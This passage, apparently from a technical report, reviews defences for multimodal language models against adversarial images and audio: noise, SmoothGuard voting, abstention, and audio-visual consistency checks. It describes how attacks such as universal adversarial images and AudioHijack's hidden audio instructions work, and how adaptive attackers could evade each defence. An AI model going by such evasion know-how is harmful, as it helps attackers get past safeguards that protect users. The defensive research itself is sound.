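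All of this work concerns still images. The method would also work on sound, since a developer can compute perturbations for an audio encoder in the same way, but the size of the perturbations would be a problem. Ziv and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio with changes of at most 0.02, close to the 4/255 (about 0.016) used in the image training. Hussain and colleagues allowed changes of at least 0.3, and some of their perturbations are stronger than the music. No encoder can recover a guitar from a recording in which the perturbation completely drowns it out, so robust training can help more against quiet attacks than loud ones.

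### Adding noise and taking a vote

A perturbation is a precise pattern, so random noise may disrupt it while leaving the picture recognisable. Malik and colleagues added noise to attacked images before giving them to LLaVA with standard CLIP. The average similarity between the vectors of clean and attacked images rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Performance on attacked images recovered from near zero to roughly the level of the robust models, and the noise hardly affected performance on clean images.

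They also tested an attacker who expects noise and optimises the perturbation over many noisy copies at once, and the defence still helped. But they acknowledge that it does not help against fully adaptive attackers with white-box access, and recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know how the system processes its input.

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a vote across ten versions of an image, the original and nine noisy copies. The model answers the same question about each. RoBERTa, a small language model, turns the ten replies into vectors, and k-means clustering splits them into two groups. The system returns the reply nearest the centre of the larger group. This assumes that the noise breaks the attack in most of the copies, so that the attacker's replies are in the minority.

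The researchers also tested whether SmoothGuard reduces harmful replies. They paired requests for harmful content with a universal adversarial image and counted an attack as successful if a safety classifier judged the reply harmful. Averaged over seven categories, SmoothGuard lowered the success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. The attack hardly worked on Qwen even without the defence, so only the LLaVA result provides much evidence. However, the paper doesn't report how often LLaVA complied when the same requests came with a harmless image. Some of the remaining successes may have nothing to do with the perturbation, and no amount of noise would prevent those.

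The defence is not very sensitive to the exact amount of noise. On a subset of the requests, the success rate fell from 58.8% without noise to 30.9% at a noise level of 0.1 and 25.8% at 0.3. Accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions about objects was highest between 0.1 and 0.2 and declined gradually above 0.3. The larger drawback is the extra computation, since every question needs ten runs of the model.

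A vote amplifies whatever most of the copies produce. If an attack always works on the original and has an independent 30% chance of surviving the noise in each noisy copy, the attacker's replies form a clear majority in only about 10% of cases. If that chance is 70%, they do so in about 90%. An attacker could therefore benefit from the vote by optimising the attack to survive the noise. Su and colleagues report no adaptive attack of this kind.

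### Disagreement as a reason to abstain

SmoothGuard always returns an answer and discards the minority replies. A more cautious system could answer only when at least eight of the ten replies agree. In the example with 30% survival, it would return the attacker's reply 0.4% of the time and the right one about 20% of the time, and abstain about 80% of the time. But if the attack survived in 95% of the copies, it would return the attacker's reply 99% of the time.

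This would need a different clustering method. With the number of groups fixed at two, k-means splits the replies even when all ten mean the same thing, so the size of the smaller group doesn't measure disagreement. Grouping replies by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would avoid the problem. The threshold would also need testing on clean clips, because replies to open questions vary for harmless reasons.

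There is some reason to doubt that consistency checks work for audio. Comparing a model's outputs across distorted versions of a recording detected AudioHijack little better than guessing, because the attack survived the distortions. SmoothGuard can be applied to audio by adding noise to the waveform or spectrogram, but its experiments used only images.

### Checking the sound against the pictures

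VideoLLaMA 2 combines audio and video only inside the language model. A separate check could compare them earlier and flag any mismatch. This requires a way to represent both in a comparable form, and researchers have used at least two.

One way to check whether a clip's sound and pictures match is to compare both with the same text label. CLIP can score how well a picture fits a label, and a similar model, CLAP, can do the same for sound. Chowdhury and colleagues multiplied such scores to select clips for their benchmark, keeping those with a combined score of at least 0.70. For the single label "fire engine", the pictures might score 0.9 and a real siren 0.8, giving 0.72, which passes. If the sound were sea waves, scoring 0.1, the product would be 0.09 and the clip would fail. The threshold is strict, since two fairly good scores of 0.8 would give 0.64 and also fail. Discarding good clips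 does no harm when building a dataset, which is how they used the check; they did not use it to defend a model.

For speech, a check can follow the lips. *AV-Lip-Sync+* (2023) describes a deepfake detector that computes one vector for the lips and one for the sound at each moment $i$, and takes the difference:

$$d_i = \lvert F_{v,i} - F_{a,i} \rvert$$

In a genuine video, the audio and visuals should stay closely matched. The method assumes that fakes are badly synchronised, which was a safer assumption in 2023 than it is now.

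*Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) covers harder cases, in which someone replaces a speaker's words and may also regenerate the lips to match. Its detector averaged 95.8% accuracy, but only 82.8% on fakes from a generator absent from its training data. The evaluation didn't include compression or background noise, and it tested replaced speech rather than perturbations optimised to fool a model.

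The closest test against adversarial perturbations comes from an older paper, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019). The paper starts from the expectation that an attack lowers the measured synchronisation between voice and lips, and reports that this drop can reveal attacks on a system that recognises speech from audio and video. Its conclusion mentions no attack aimed at the check itself. The speech recogniser also has a visible speaker to work with, whereas people ask audio-visual language models about all kinds of scenes.

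### Where a consistency check fails

Many unmanipulated videos would fail the check. A documentary may have a narrator who never appears, a phone may ring outside the frame, or someone may add a song to a holiday video. If a fifth of ordinary clips failed and one clip in 1,000 were manipulated, even a check that caught every manipulation would raise about 200 false alarms for each correct one. The check would be more useful as a note to the model, applied only when the question assumes that the sound comes from something on screen.

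Perturbations cause the opposite problem, because the check also relies on an encoder. If that encoder differs from the model's and the perturbation doesn't transfer, the check detects a guitar in both tracks and raises no alarm, while the model answers "violin". If the check uses the model's encoder, it may detect a violin in the sound and a guitar in the pictures, and raise the alarm. The check therefore works best on perturbations that mislead it in the same way as the model. A loud perturbation may still trigger it by disturbing many encoders at once, as the one made on VideoLLaMA 2 did to some extent.

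But using the model's own encoder makes an adaptive attack easier. The attacker already has its gradients and can optimise the altered sound to keep a high score for "guitar" while making the model answer another question wrongly, such as how many notes the guitarist plays. An attacker who also controls the pictures can alter both sound and pictures to match the same false scene.

Some attacks wouldn't need that adjustment. AudioHijack hides its instruction in something that resembles room echo, and the song around it still sounds like a song. If the video shows the band playing, the sound and the pictures match in everything that a consistency check compares.
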